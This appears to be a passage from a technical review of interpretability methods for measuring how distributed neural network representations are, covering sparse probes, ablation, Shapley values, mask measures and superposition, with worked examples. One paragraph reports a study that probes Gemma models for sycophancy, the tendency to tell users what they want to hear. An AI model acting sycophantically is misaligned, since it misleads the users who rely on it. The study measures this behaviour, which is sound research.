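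*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) looked for the smallest set of units on which a probe is nearly as accurate as a probe on the whole network. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the layers' outputs, not MLP neurons, so in a transformer the counts refer to axes that have no special role in the architecture. The table gives the counts for two early transformers, BERT (9,984 coordinates) and T-ELMo (7,168), under two limits on how much accuracy the probe could lose.

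| What the probe identifies | BERT, 0.5 points | BERT, 2 points | T-ELMo, 0.5 points | T-ELMo, 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 250 | 430 | 215 |
| Type of meaning | 400 | 250 | 716 | 286 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 600 | 860 | 430 |
| Role in sentence structure | 1,500 | 698 | 2,365 | 716 |

Reading out sentence structure took more coordinates than reading out part of speech in both models. For part of speech, T-ELMo needed more coordinates than BERT under the strict limit but fewer under the loose one. As a share of its total coordinates, T-ELMo needed more than BERT under both limits.

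A probe with many inputs can also memorise words. To test this, Durrani and colleagues gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. A probe on all of BERT's coordinates was right about 82% of the time, compared with about 64% for a probe on the 400 coordinates chosen for part of speech. A small probe's success is therefore better evidence that the network itself represents a property.

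Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, built sets of coordinates by adding the most helpful one at each step. Choosing 50 of the 768 coordinates in BERT's final layer this way would ordinarily require training roughly 38,400 probes. They instead fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the activations for each value of a property, such as past or present tense. They could get the Gaussian for any subset of coordinates by deleting the other coordinates from the mean and covariance, so they had to fit each Gaussian only once.

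They scored each set by its mutual information with the property,

$$I(V;H) = H(V) - H(V \mid H),$$

where $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about the property's value $V$, in bits, and $H(V \mid H)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations $H$ are known. This guards against a weakness of accuracy. In Latin, their probe averaged just over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the estimated information was close to zero.

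Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's coordinates were enough to encode a typical grammatical property, compared with about ten in fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. The best two fastText coordinates had about twice as much information as the best two in BERT, but with 50 coordinates the amounts were nearly equal. The estimates are lower bounds, because real activations don't follow bell curves exactly.

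The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, combined two classifiers with several rankings of units in 156 tests. In about half the tests, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best units. Needing only a few units may therefore reflect a powerful classifier rather than concentrated information.

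### Dedicated neurons and combinations in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects):

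$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Features of a whole passage often seemed to have a dedicated neuron, usually in the middle layers. Individual neurons responded to French text, to code in the programming language Go, and to documents from the US Patent Office. The Go neuron responded to the word *return* in Go code but not in other programming languages. However, the French neuron also responded to French names within text in other languages, and nobody could check every rare input that might activate a neuron.

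Compound words gave a different result. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to phrases such as *social security* but not to other phrases containing *social* or *security*. Many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but in a wider sample of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three neurons separated *social security* from nearly everything else. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on what the probe has to distinguish the concept from.

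A neuron can also score highly on one concept while responding to a more general feature. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the probe's training data to affect the score.

Some features could not be read out well from any small set of neurons. Probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these probes detected signs of an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself.

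On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some very simple features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. One possible reason is that a large model can replace a general neuron with several specific ones. For example, it might replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, so a probe for capitals would need more neurons. All seven models came from one family and were trained on the same text, so other families may not show the same trends.

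### Random units and other bases

Finding a small set of units that predicts a concept is less informative if other sets predict it equally well. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) tests this for neurons that predict whether a language model's answer is a hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as fact. For each of seven set sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, it compared the chosen set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. On a trivia dataset, the chosen neurons predicted hallucinations better than the random average for every model and size, but their advantage shrank as the sets grew, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. The chosen neurons are therefore an efficient way to read the information, but many other neurons also carry it.

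Other recent results depend on the layer, the model or the basis. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that probes for numbers in the middle layers of a small Llama model have very few large weights, while its input and output vectors represent numbers in a more distributed way. Two larger models from other families also had more distributed number codes in their middle layers. Sparsity showed no relation to how well the models did arithmetic.

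*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma models. A probe on residual-stream coordinates had many small weights and no large ones. A probe on SAE features had a handful of large weights and was easier to interpret but less accurate. How distributed sycophancy looked therefore depended on the basis. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that a small set of units in the models' hidden states contains most of the information about expected reward.

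### When many units repeat the same information

In the code with ten weak units, each new unit helped because its random variation was independent of the rest. Now suppose the variation is partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two units. The accuracy for $k$ units becomes $\Phi\big(0.524\sqrt{k/(1+0.5(k-1))}\big)$:

| Units in the probe | Independent variation | Correlation of 0.5 |
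|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 77% | 73% |
| 5 | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 76% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 77% |

When units are correlated, the score levels off after the first few are added. A researcher might conclude that only those few represent the concept, although all 100 respond to it equally strongly. The ten-copies code is the extreme case. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen neurons and probing again, which would reveal the copies one by one.

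Correlation also makes the choice of units arbitrary. If two units are nearly identical, small accidents in the training examples can determine which one the probe uses. Dalvi, Durrani and their co-workers tried to keep such groups together by adding a penalty to the classifier's training,

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of its two parts. Suppose ten identical units need a total weight of 1. The sum of absolute weights is 1 whether one unit has all the weight or each has a tenth. The sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.1 if they share it equally, so the penalty favours sharing. But each copy then has a weight of only 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated unit with a weight of 0.2, even if the concept depends mainly on the copies.

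Researchers can also directly measure how much neurons duplicate each other. Bansal and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the activations of every pair of neurons. Mutual information was higher in networks that relied on a misleading shortcut, such as the colour of a digit, and lower in networks that memorised individual examples. In a network that relies on a shortcut, one neuron may be enough to read the cue because many neurons respond to it.

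### Smearedness

Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure that increases with duplication. They studied small networks that controlled a simulated agent with four sensors. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, so it needed to track a block's size, its direction of movement and whether it was to the left or right.

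For each concept $j$ and each hidden unit, or node, $i$, they calculated

$$M_{ji} = I(W_j ; B_i \mid S),$$

the information in bits that the node's state $B_i$ provides about the concept $W_j$ beyond what the sensors $S$ already show. A node that merely copies a sensor therefore scores zero. They then added up the overlaps in this table in two ways:

$$\text{sharing} = \sum_i \sum_{j>k} \min(M_{ji}, M_{ki}), \qquad \text{spread} = \sum_j \sum_{i>l} \min(M_{ji}, M_{jl}).$$

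The sharing score compares every pair of concepts within a node, and the spread score compares every pair of nodes for a concept. For example, a node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size adds the smaller value from each pair, $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7$, to the sharing score. The paper calls both scores "smearedness", and its equations and prose use the labels $S_N$ and $S_C$ for opposite scores.

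Hintze and colleagues used mutation and selection to evolve three kinds of network, each with ten hidden nodes. They evolved 400 populations of each kind over 10,000 generations and analysed the networks that learned to handle all 64 starting positions. Markov Brains, networks of logic gates with evolvable wiring, had the lowest smearedness on both scores. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have special circuits for storing information, came next, and ordinary recurrent networks had the highest.

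The Markov Brains also coped best when some sensor readings were random, and the recurrent networks coped worst. This does not contradict the 1980s argument that distributed codes resist damage, because that argument concerned lost units, not faulty inputs. The experiment also does not show that smearedness makes networks cope worse with random readings, because the three kinds of network also differ in their wiring, and Markov Brains use on-off values while the others use continuous ones.

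Smearedness and sparse probes can rank the same codes in opposite orders. The table compares three ways to represent a concept that is present half the time, assuming the sensors provide no information about it.

| Code for one concept | Units a perfect linear probe needs | Spread score |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | 1 | 0 |
| Ten identical copies | 1 | 45 |
| Units A and B from the earlier example | 2 | 0 |

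Ten copies of a unit make 45 pairs, each with an overlap of 1 bit. Unit A carries 0.5 bits of information about the concept and unit B carries none, so their overlap is zero, even though both units are needed to identify the concept reliably. The sparse probe ranks this pair as the most distributed code, while the spread score ranks it the same as a single dedicated unit.

The spread score misses the pair because it measures nodes one at a time. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), an earlier study of such agents, notes that finding the best combination of nodes for each feature would require searching all partitions of the network. Ten nodes can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways.

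### Information the network does not use

Both methods measure what an observer could learn from the units, which may differ from what the network uses. For example, if a layer of a language model preserves the identity of each word, an observer can train a probe on that layer to predict the word's usual part of speech, whether or not later layers use that information.

Antverg and Belinkov found a gap of this kind in a multilingual version of BERT, where the best coordinates for reading a property were not the best ones for changing it. For small sets of coordinates, the ranking from the bell-curve method usually gave the most accurate probes. They then shifted the top coordinates towards their average values for another tense, gender or number, and checked whether the model's predicted word changed in just that respect. For English tense in an early layer, shifting 150 coordinates from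 the bell-curve ranking produced the intended change in 26% of predictions. Shifting only 30 coordinates from a simple ranking by differences in mean activation produced it in 38%.

Gurnee and colleagues met the same problem with neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Switching off individual neurons had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. Either the model had already computed the fact elsewhere and the neurons merely responded to it, or other neurons compensated.

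## Measuring how many units a network relies on

Ablation tests which units a network uses more directly than probing does. But removing a single unit often does no damage, as with the neurons for gender and occupation in Pythia, so researchers also remove units in combination. They have used the results to build measures of distributedness.

### Removing units in random order

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used cumulative ablation, switching off units one after another in random order and measuring accuracy along the way. Accuracy starts at the level of the intact network and ends at the level of guessing. A steep fall means that the network can't lose many units without becoming much less accurate.

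Morcos and colleagues used the curves of accuracy against units removed to compare memorising with generalising. They shuffled some of the labels in three image datasets, so that a network could learn the shuffled labels only by memorising them. Nearly all the networks reached close to 100% accuracy on their training images, but those trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, which makes a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter. The networks trained with shuffled labels were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the units at once, so the difference was not limited to directions aligned with single units.

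Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, with the same architecture and training images, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a further 192 networks trained on correct labels with various training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

A steep curve doesn't show how many units represent a concept. The table compares three ways a layer of 100 units could represent one concept, giving for each the probability that the network can still recognise the concept after random ablation.

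| Code | 10 units removed | 50 units removed |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | 90% | 50% |
| Ten copies, any one of which is enough | over 99.99% | 99.94% |
| Ten units, all of them necessary | 33% | 0.06% |

The last two codes both use ten units, yet the curve for the single dedicated unit falls between theirs. Cumulative ablation measures how fragile a code is, and a code can be robust because it has copies or because most units in the layer are idle.

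Morcos and colleagues found signs of copying in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off a random share of the units at each training step. They reasoned that a memorising network could make just enough copies to withstand losing that share. Networks trained on shuffled labels kept their accuracy until about the same share of units was removed as in training, and then it fell quickly. Networks trained on correct labels were much more robust beyond that point.

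The results of an ablation also depend on the value that replaces the unit's activation. In networks trained on small photographs, setting the activation to the unit's average did more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues used zero throughout.

### Damage confined to particular classes

Morcos and colleagues also compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage from removing it. The rank correlation was only 0.10 in a network that classified digits. It was −0.43 in one that classified small photographs, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers.

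These comparisons used performance averaged over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately. They studied an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of place, in which one unit responded to beds. Switching that unit off lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

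In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Some large losses will occur by chance when the worst of 365 classes is picked and each class has only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on randomly rotated directions, and removing these caused smaller losses than removing units. Class selectivity predicted a unit's largest class loss well but its overall loss poorly, so the two teams' results are compatible.

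To see how many units a class relied on, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, at each step choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. A typical class thus depended heavily on a small group of units, but rarely on just one. This method can miss redundant units, because if either of two units is enough, removing just one of them does no damage.

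Copies cause a similar problem for a measure in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). The paper removes each of 20 hidden units in turn and calculates how much the loss of accuracy for a class varies from unit to unit. A large variation suggests that a few units represent the class, and a small one suggests that all the units do about equally. But if the class had two dedicated units with identical roles, removing either one would cause no loss, so the variation would be zero and the class would look evenly distributed.

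### Contributions averaged over combinations

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether removing single elements was adequate even for simple neural systems. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, give a clear example of how this method can fail. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

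Removing the neuron labelled 0 had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Neuron 0's activity made the player do nothing, and its connection to itself limited that activity. Without that connection, an input from another neuron drove neuron 0 so strongly that the player froze. Removing the whole neuron also removed that input, so the player kept moving.

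To take such interactions into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, had applied it to neural networks. Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are working. Start with every unit off, switch the units on one at a time in some order, and note how much performance changes when unit $i$ comes on. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of this change over all $n!$ possible orders:

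$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_{\pi,i}\big)\Big],$$

where $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The values of all the units add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every unit off. A unit that tends to make performance worse has a negative value. In the game-playing network, neuron 0 had the highest value of all, and the neuron that drove it had a negative one.

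### The Index of Distributed Computation

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, convert Shapley values into a score of distributedness. Their Index of Distributed Computation (IDC) is the normalised entropy of the squared contributions:

$$\text{IDC} = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}.$$

The index is 0 if one unit makes the whole contribution and 1 if all units contribute equally. Suppose four units contribute 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.16, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.34, so the shares $p_i$ are 0.47, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.03. The entropy is 0.917, and dividing by $\ln 4$ gives an index of 0.66. Without squaring, the index would be 0.86. Squaring lowers it by giving the two larger contributions more weight.

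Squaring also removes the sign, so a unit that lowers performance by 0.4 counts as much as one that raises it by 0.4.

The index also depends on the layer's size. Adding 196 idle units to the four in the example lowers it from 0.66 to 0.17, although the network still relies on the same four units. To compare layers of different sizes, a researcher can convert the index into an effective number of units, $n^{\text{IDC}}$, which is 2.5 in both cases.

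Dixit and colleagues found that penalising large weights during training, a form of regularisation, concentrated a digit classifier's computation in a few influential neurons, which lowered the index. By contrast, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made networks less dependent on individual units.

### Masks that leave a task intact

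Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of asking how well the network performs after a given ablation, they ask which ablations are likely, given that the network performs well. They describe each ablation by a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every unit left alone and a 0 for every unit switched off. If all masks are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

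$$P(m \mid \text{success}) = \frac{A_m}{\sum_k A_k},$$

where $A_m$ is the network's accuracy on the task under mask $m$, and the sum runs over all possible masks. If a task can't do without a unit, nearly all the probability goes to masks that keep the unit. If the unit makes no difference, masks that keep it and masks that remove it are equally probable.

This formula favours accurate masks only weakly. A mask with 95% accuracy is only 1.9 times as probable as one with 50%. Nam and colleagues therefore replace each accuracy $p$ with the odds $p/(1-p)$, which are 19 for the first mask and 1 for the second. The result is no longer strictly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives, but it favours accurate masks much more strongly.

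The next step is to find each unit's probability $q_i$ of staying on, by adding up the probabilities of all the masks that keep it. The uncertainty about whether the unit stays on is the entropy

$$H_i = -q_i\log_2 q_i - (1-q_i)\log_2(1-q_i),$$

which is 1 bit if $q_i$ is one half and 0 if the unit is always on or always off. The unit's importance is $1 - H_i$, and the distributedness of the task is the sum over all $d$ units:

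$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(1 - H_i) = d - \sum_{i=1}^{d} H_i.$$

For example, suppose accuracy is 95% with a unit and 50% without it, whatever the other units do. Using odds, $q_i$ is 0.95 and the unit's importance is 0.71. Using the original formula, $q_i$ is 0.66 and the importance is 0.07.

A unit has the same importance whether $q_i$ is 0.95 or 0.05, so a unit that harms performance on the task counts as much as one that the task needs. A task with one essential unit and nine units that ruin its performance would get a score of 10. Nam and colleagues intend this, since both kinds of unit affect the task, but it means $D$ is not simply a count of the units a task relies on. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher has to check whether $q_i$ is above or below one half.

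Nam and colleagues tested the method on a small model of human knowledge about animals. The model receives one of 350 animals and one of 36 tasks. Each task covers one class of features, such as an animal's behaviour or where it lives. A layer of 24 units, with activations between 0 and 1, represents the task. This layer has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible masks. Because most features are false for most animals, they used an accuracy score that gives zero to a model that always answers "no".

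Across the 36 tasks, $D$ had a correlation of 0.92 with the L1 norm, the sum of the layer's activations. The two are bound to be related in this model, because switching off a unit that is already close to zero changes little. For individual units, the correlation between activation and importance was weaker, at 0.66, and many highly active units had little importance. Measuring activity was therefore enough to rank the tasks by $D$ fairly well, but not to identify the important units.

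Nam and colleagues also expected the model to use more units for tasks it learned early. They ranked the tasks by when accuracy first rose above zero, and this order had a correlation of 0.75 with the summed entropies and 0.57 with the L1 norm. But they justify using odds partly because the original formula doesn't reproduce the learning order, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence for their version of the measure than an independent test would be.

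The masks also show how much the tasks share units. Knowing whether one unit stayed on typically reduced uncertainty about the task by about 4%, whereas knowing the whole mask reduced it by 83% on average. Few units were used for only one task, and the combination of units identified the task.

### When either of two units is enough

A layer with two units shows how these measures differ. In the first case, the network succeeds if either unit is on, and in the second, only if both are.

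Removing one unit at a time finds no important units in the first case, where either unit is enough, and two in the second, where both are necessary. The Shapley values are the same in both cases. If either unit is enough, the first one turned on raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. If both are necessary, performance rises from 0 to 1 only when the second is turned on. Each unit comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is one half and the index is 1 in both cases.

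For the mask measure, suppose that all successful masks are equally probable and the others have probability zero. If either unit alone is enough, the masks (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) succeed. Each unit is on in two of the three, so $q_i = 2/3$, $H_i = 0.918$ and $D = 2 - 1.837 = 0.16$. If the network needs both units, only (1, 1) succeeds, so both entropies are zero and $D = 2$.

The table adds two more cases. In the first, the network relies on only one unit, and the other contributes nothing. In the second, unit B causes an error that unit A corrects, so the network fails only if B is on and A is off. This is how the driving input and the self-connection affected neuron 0 in the game-playing network.

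| Case | Important by single ablation | Shapley values | IDC | Mask measure $D$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | ½, ½ | 1 | 0.16 | −1 |
| Both units are necessary | 2 | ½, ½ | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| One unit does all the work | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A corrects B's error | 1 | ½, −½ | 1 | 0.16 | +1 |

The last column shows a measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag use for pairs of units. It is the joint contribution of the two units minus what each contributes when the other is off. A negative result means the units duplicate each other, and a positive one means their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Unlike the index, this measure distinguishes the first two cases.

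Adding copies of a unit moves the scores in opposite directions. $D$ is 1 for one dedicated unit, 0.16 with a second copy, and less than 0.00001 with ten copies. The index is 1 for any number of equal copies in a layer with no other units. Both results are valid because the index measures how evenly the credit is shared, while $D$ measures how firmly success constrains the state of each unit. A researcher who used only the index could call the ten-copy code completely distributed, while one who used only $D$ could call it barely represented.

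Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such a case in a real network, which they report in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. Six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B promote words beginning with a vowel after *an*. They tested all 64 ways to keep or remove the six, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers switched off, and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model, where 0 means no change. The score was 0.06 with all six neurons kept, at most 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. Keeping only the strongest neuron and one of the others was enough to bring it down to 0.07.

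No single neuron in this group of six was necessary, although two were nearly sufficient and removing all six did severe damage. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the score from 0.05 to 7.37. So a group that a model uses for one purpose may have a single critical neuron or none.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that ablating one unit at a time can't distinguish a computation copied across many units from one that no single unit performs alone, and it compares units with the computation they help perform. In the first layer of the model it studies, single units reproduced each of a handful of operations with a correlation above 0.9, which suggests about 180 copies of each. In two deeper layers, the best single unit reached a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7, and each operation combined 15 to 40 units.

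### Activation spectroscopy

The mask measure $D$ adds up the importance of individual units, so it can miss effects that depend on their joint state. Suppose a network succeeds when two units are both on or both off, and fails otherwise. Each unit is on in one of the two successful masks, so $q_i$ is one half and $D$ is zero, although the output depends entirely on the two units. To detect these effects, Nam and colleagues also compare the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the units' entropies. In this example, the entropy of the whole mask is 1 bit, 50% less than the units' total of 2 bits. In the animal model, it was only 4.6% less, which suggests that interactions between units had little effect there.

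Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, search for the groups of units that have a joint effect. They reduce each unit's activation to $+1$ or $-1$ and write the network's output as a sum over all possible groups $S$ of units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

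The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ measures how closely the output follows the product of the group's activations. If the output is 1 when two units agree and −1 when they differ, then $f = x_1x_2$, so the pair has a coefficient of 1 and each unit on its own has a coefficient of 0.

The two main test cases have coefficients of the same size. With success as 1 and failure as −1, they are

$$f_{\text{either}} = \tfrac12(1 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2), \qquad f_{\text{both}} = \tfrac12(-1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2).$$

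The sign of the pair's coefficient separates them, much as the interaction measure does. This works only if all four combinations of activity occur. If two copies are always on or off together, it is impossible to tell their effects apart. Activation spectroscopy uses only combinations that occur in the data, and it has a filter that keeps one of these copies and marks the other as redundant.

Restricting the analysis to real activity also avoids a weakness of ablation, which can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Reing and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an input that was always 1 to a small network. The input carried no information, yet ablation, Shapley values and several other methods rated it as important, often as the most important. Activation spectroscopy gave it no importance and matched the true importance of the other inputs exactly. However, they defined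 true importance as how often flipping an input changes the output, which equals a sum of squared coefficients $\hat f(S)^2$. Activation spectroscopy estimates those coefficients, so the comparison favoured it.

Reing and colleagues then varied dropout in a digit classifier. They concluded that more dropout made the network less distributed, because the groups became smaller and more units were redundant with them. Zhou and colleagues found that with dropout in the last convolutional layer of their image network, removing a single unit did much less damage to any class. They drew the opposite conclusion, that information about each class had spread across the units. Copying would explain both results, since a network with several copies of each small group can lose one unit with little damage.

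Reing and colleagues found that joint effects between neurons were rare in a language model that classifies the emotion of a sentence. They reversed the state of selected neurons in one layer, setting active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their average activation. Changing at least one of the groups of neurons they had identified altered the classification of 32.4% of sentences. Changing individual neurons led to a different result from changing their group in only 0.96% of cases. In one of these cases, changing a single neuron altered the predicted emotion, but changing two others along with it cancelled the effect.

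### The cost of testing combinations

Every additional unit doubles the number of masks. Nam and colleagues needed nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to calculate the exact distribution for 24 units and 36 tasks, so 34 units would take about 100,000 hours. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and more than $10^{4{,}000}$ possible masks.

Large networks therefore require sampling. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated their Shapley values from 1,000 random orders instead of all possible ones. For a layer of 200 units, 1,000 orders would still require testing the network about 200,000 times. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to build masks by switching off one unit at a time, so that it produced each mask about as often as the exact distribution would. This took about 1% of the computing time, and the match was close, with small but statistically detectable errors.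 They expect training to become harder as the number of units grows, because the second network must make more choices in sequence.

Removing larger components also reduces the computation needed. Dixit and colleagues applied their method to Mixtral, a language model that sends each token to a few of its "experts", which are separate MLP blocks. Treating experts as the units made the analysis feasible, but it still took nine days on one GPU. Expert-level contributions also don't show how widely computation is spread across the thousands of neurons inside each expert.

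## Representing more concepts than there are units

Probing and ablation look for the units involved in a chosen concept or task, so neither shows how many concepts a layer represents in total. A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if only a few of the concepts are present at a time. Their directions in activation space can then overlap with little confusion between them. Olah calls this superposition and distinguishes it from composition.

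### Several meanings in one word vector

Older language systems gave each word one fixed vector, which they learned from the words that appeared near it. A word with several meanings therefore had a single vector for all of them. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

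$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1\,v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2\,v_{\text{drawn match}} + \cdots$$

Their theory predicts that each meaning's weight is its share of the word's uses. If *tie* referred to clothing 60% of the time and to a drawn match 40%, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

To test this, they made up ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words of each pair with a single new one throughout Wikipedia. They then learned a vector for each new word and measured its cosine with the predicted sum, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For one common type of word vector, the average cosine was 0.91 with ten pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. By comparison, two random directions in the 300 dimensions of these vectors typically have a cosine of only about 0.06 in magnitude.

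Recovering the meanings from the sum is harder, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues made the problem solvable by requiring all words to draw on one shared set of directions, with at most five directions per word. About 2,000 directions worked best. The five for *tie* related to clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singing. Opera singing was an error, of a kind the method often makes. Two thousand directions can't all be at right angles in 300 dimensions, but the overlaps do limited harm because each word uses so few directions.

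### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt m$ in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. In that space, 20,000 random directions form 200 million pairs, but the chance that any pair has a cosine outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is only about 3%. For any fixed nonzero limit on the size of the cosines, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$.

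Suppose each of these 20,000 directions represents a feature, and a later unit detects a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. If the feature is absent and $k$ others are present with a strength of 1, the result is the sum of $k$ small cosines instead of zero. This error is called interference, and its typical size is $\sqrt{k/m}$. A threshold of 0.5 removes most of it if few features are present, but not if many are:

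| Features present | Typical interference | Absent features above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | fewer than 0.01 on average |
| 100 | 0.32 | about 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | about 5,900 |

A unit can apply the threshold by subtracting 0.5 and then using ReLU. A purely linear network would pass all the small errors on to the next layer.

This is consistent with the earlier result that $m$ on-off units can represent at most $m$ features, because that result assumes the features can appear in any combination, and here most combinations never occur. There are about $2.8 \times 10^{36}$ ways to choose ten features out of 20,000, and 122 on-off units have enough patterns for each choice to have a different one.

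### A network that learns to overlap its features

Room for overlapping directions doesn't show that training will produce them. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with small networks that had to compress a list of features and then restore it. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

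$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

where $h$ has only $m$ units, fewer than there are features. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the constants $b$ let the network filter out small errors. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Without ReLU, overlap never pays. The loss of a linear version behaves like

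$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1-|W_i|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference. With two equally important features and one hidden unit, ignoring the second feature gives a total penalty of 1. Giving the features opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, reduces the first sum to 0 but raises the second to 2.

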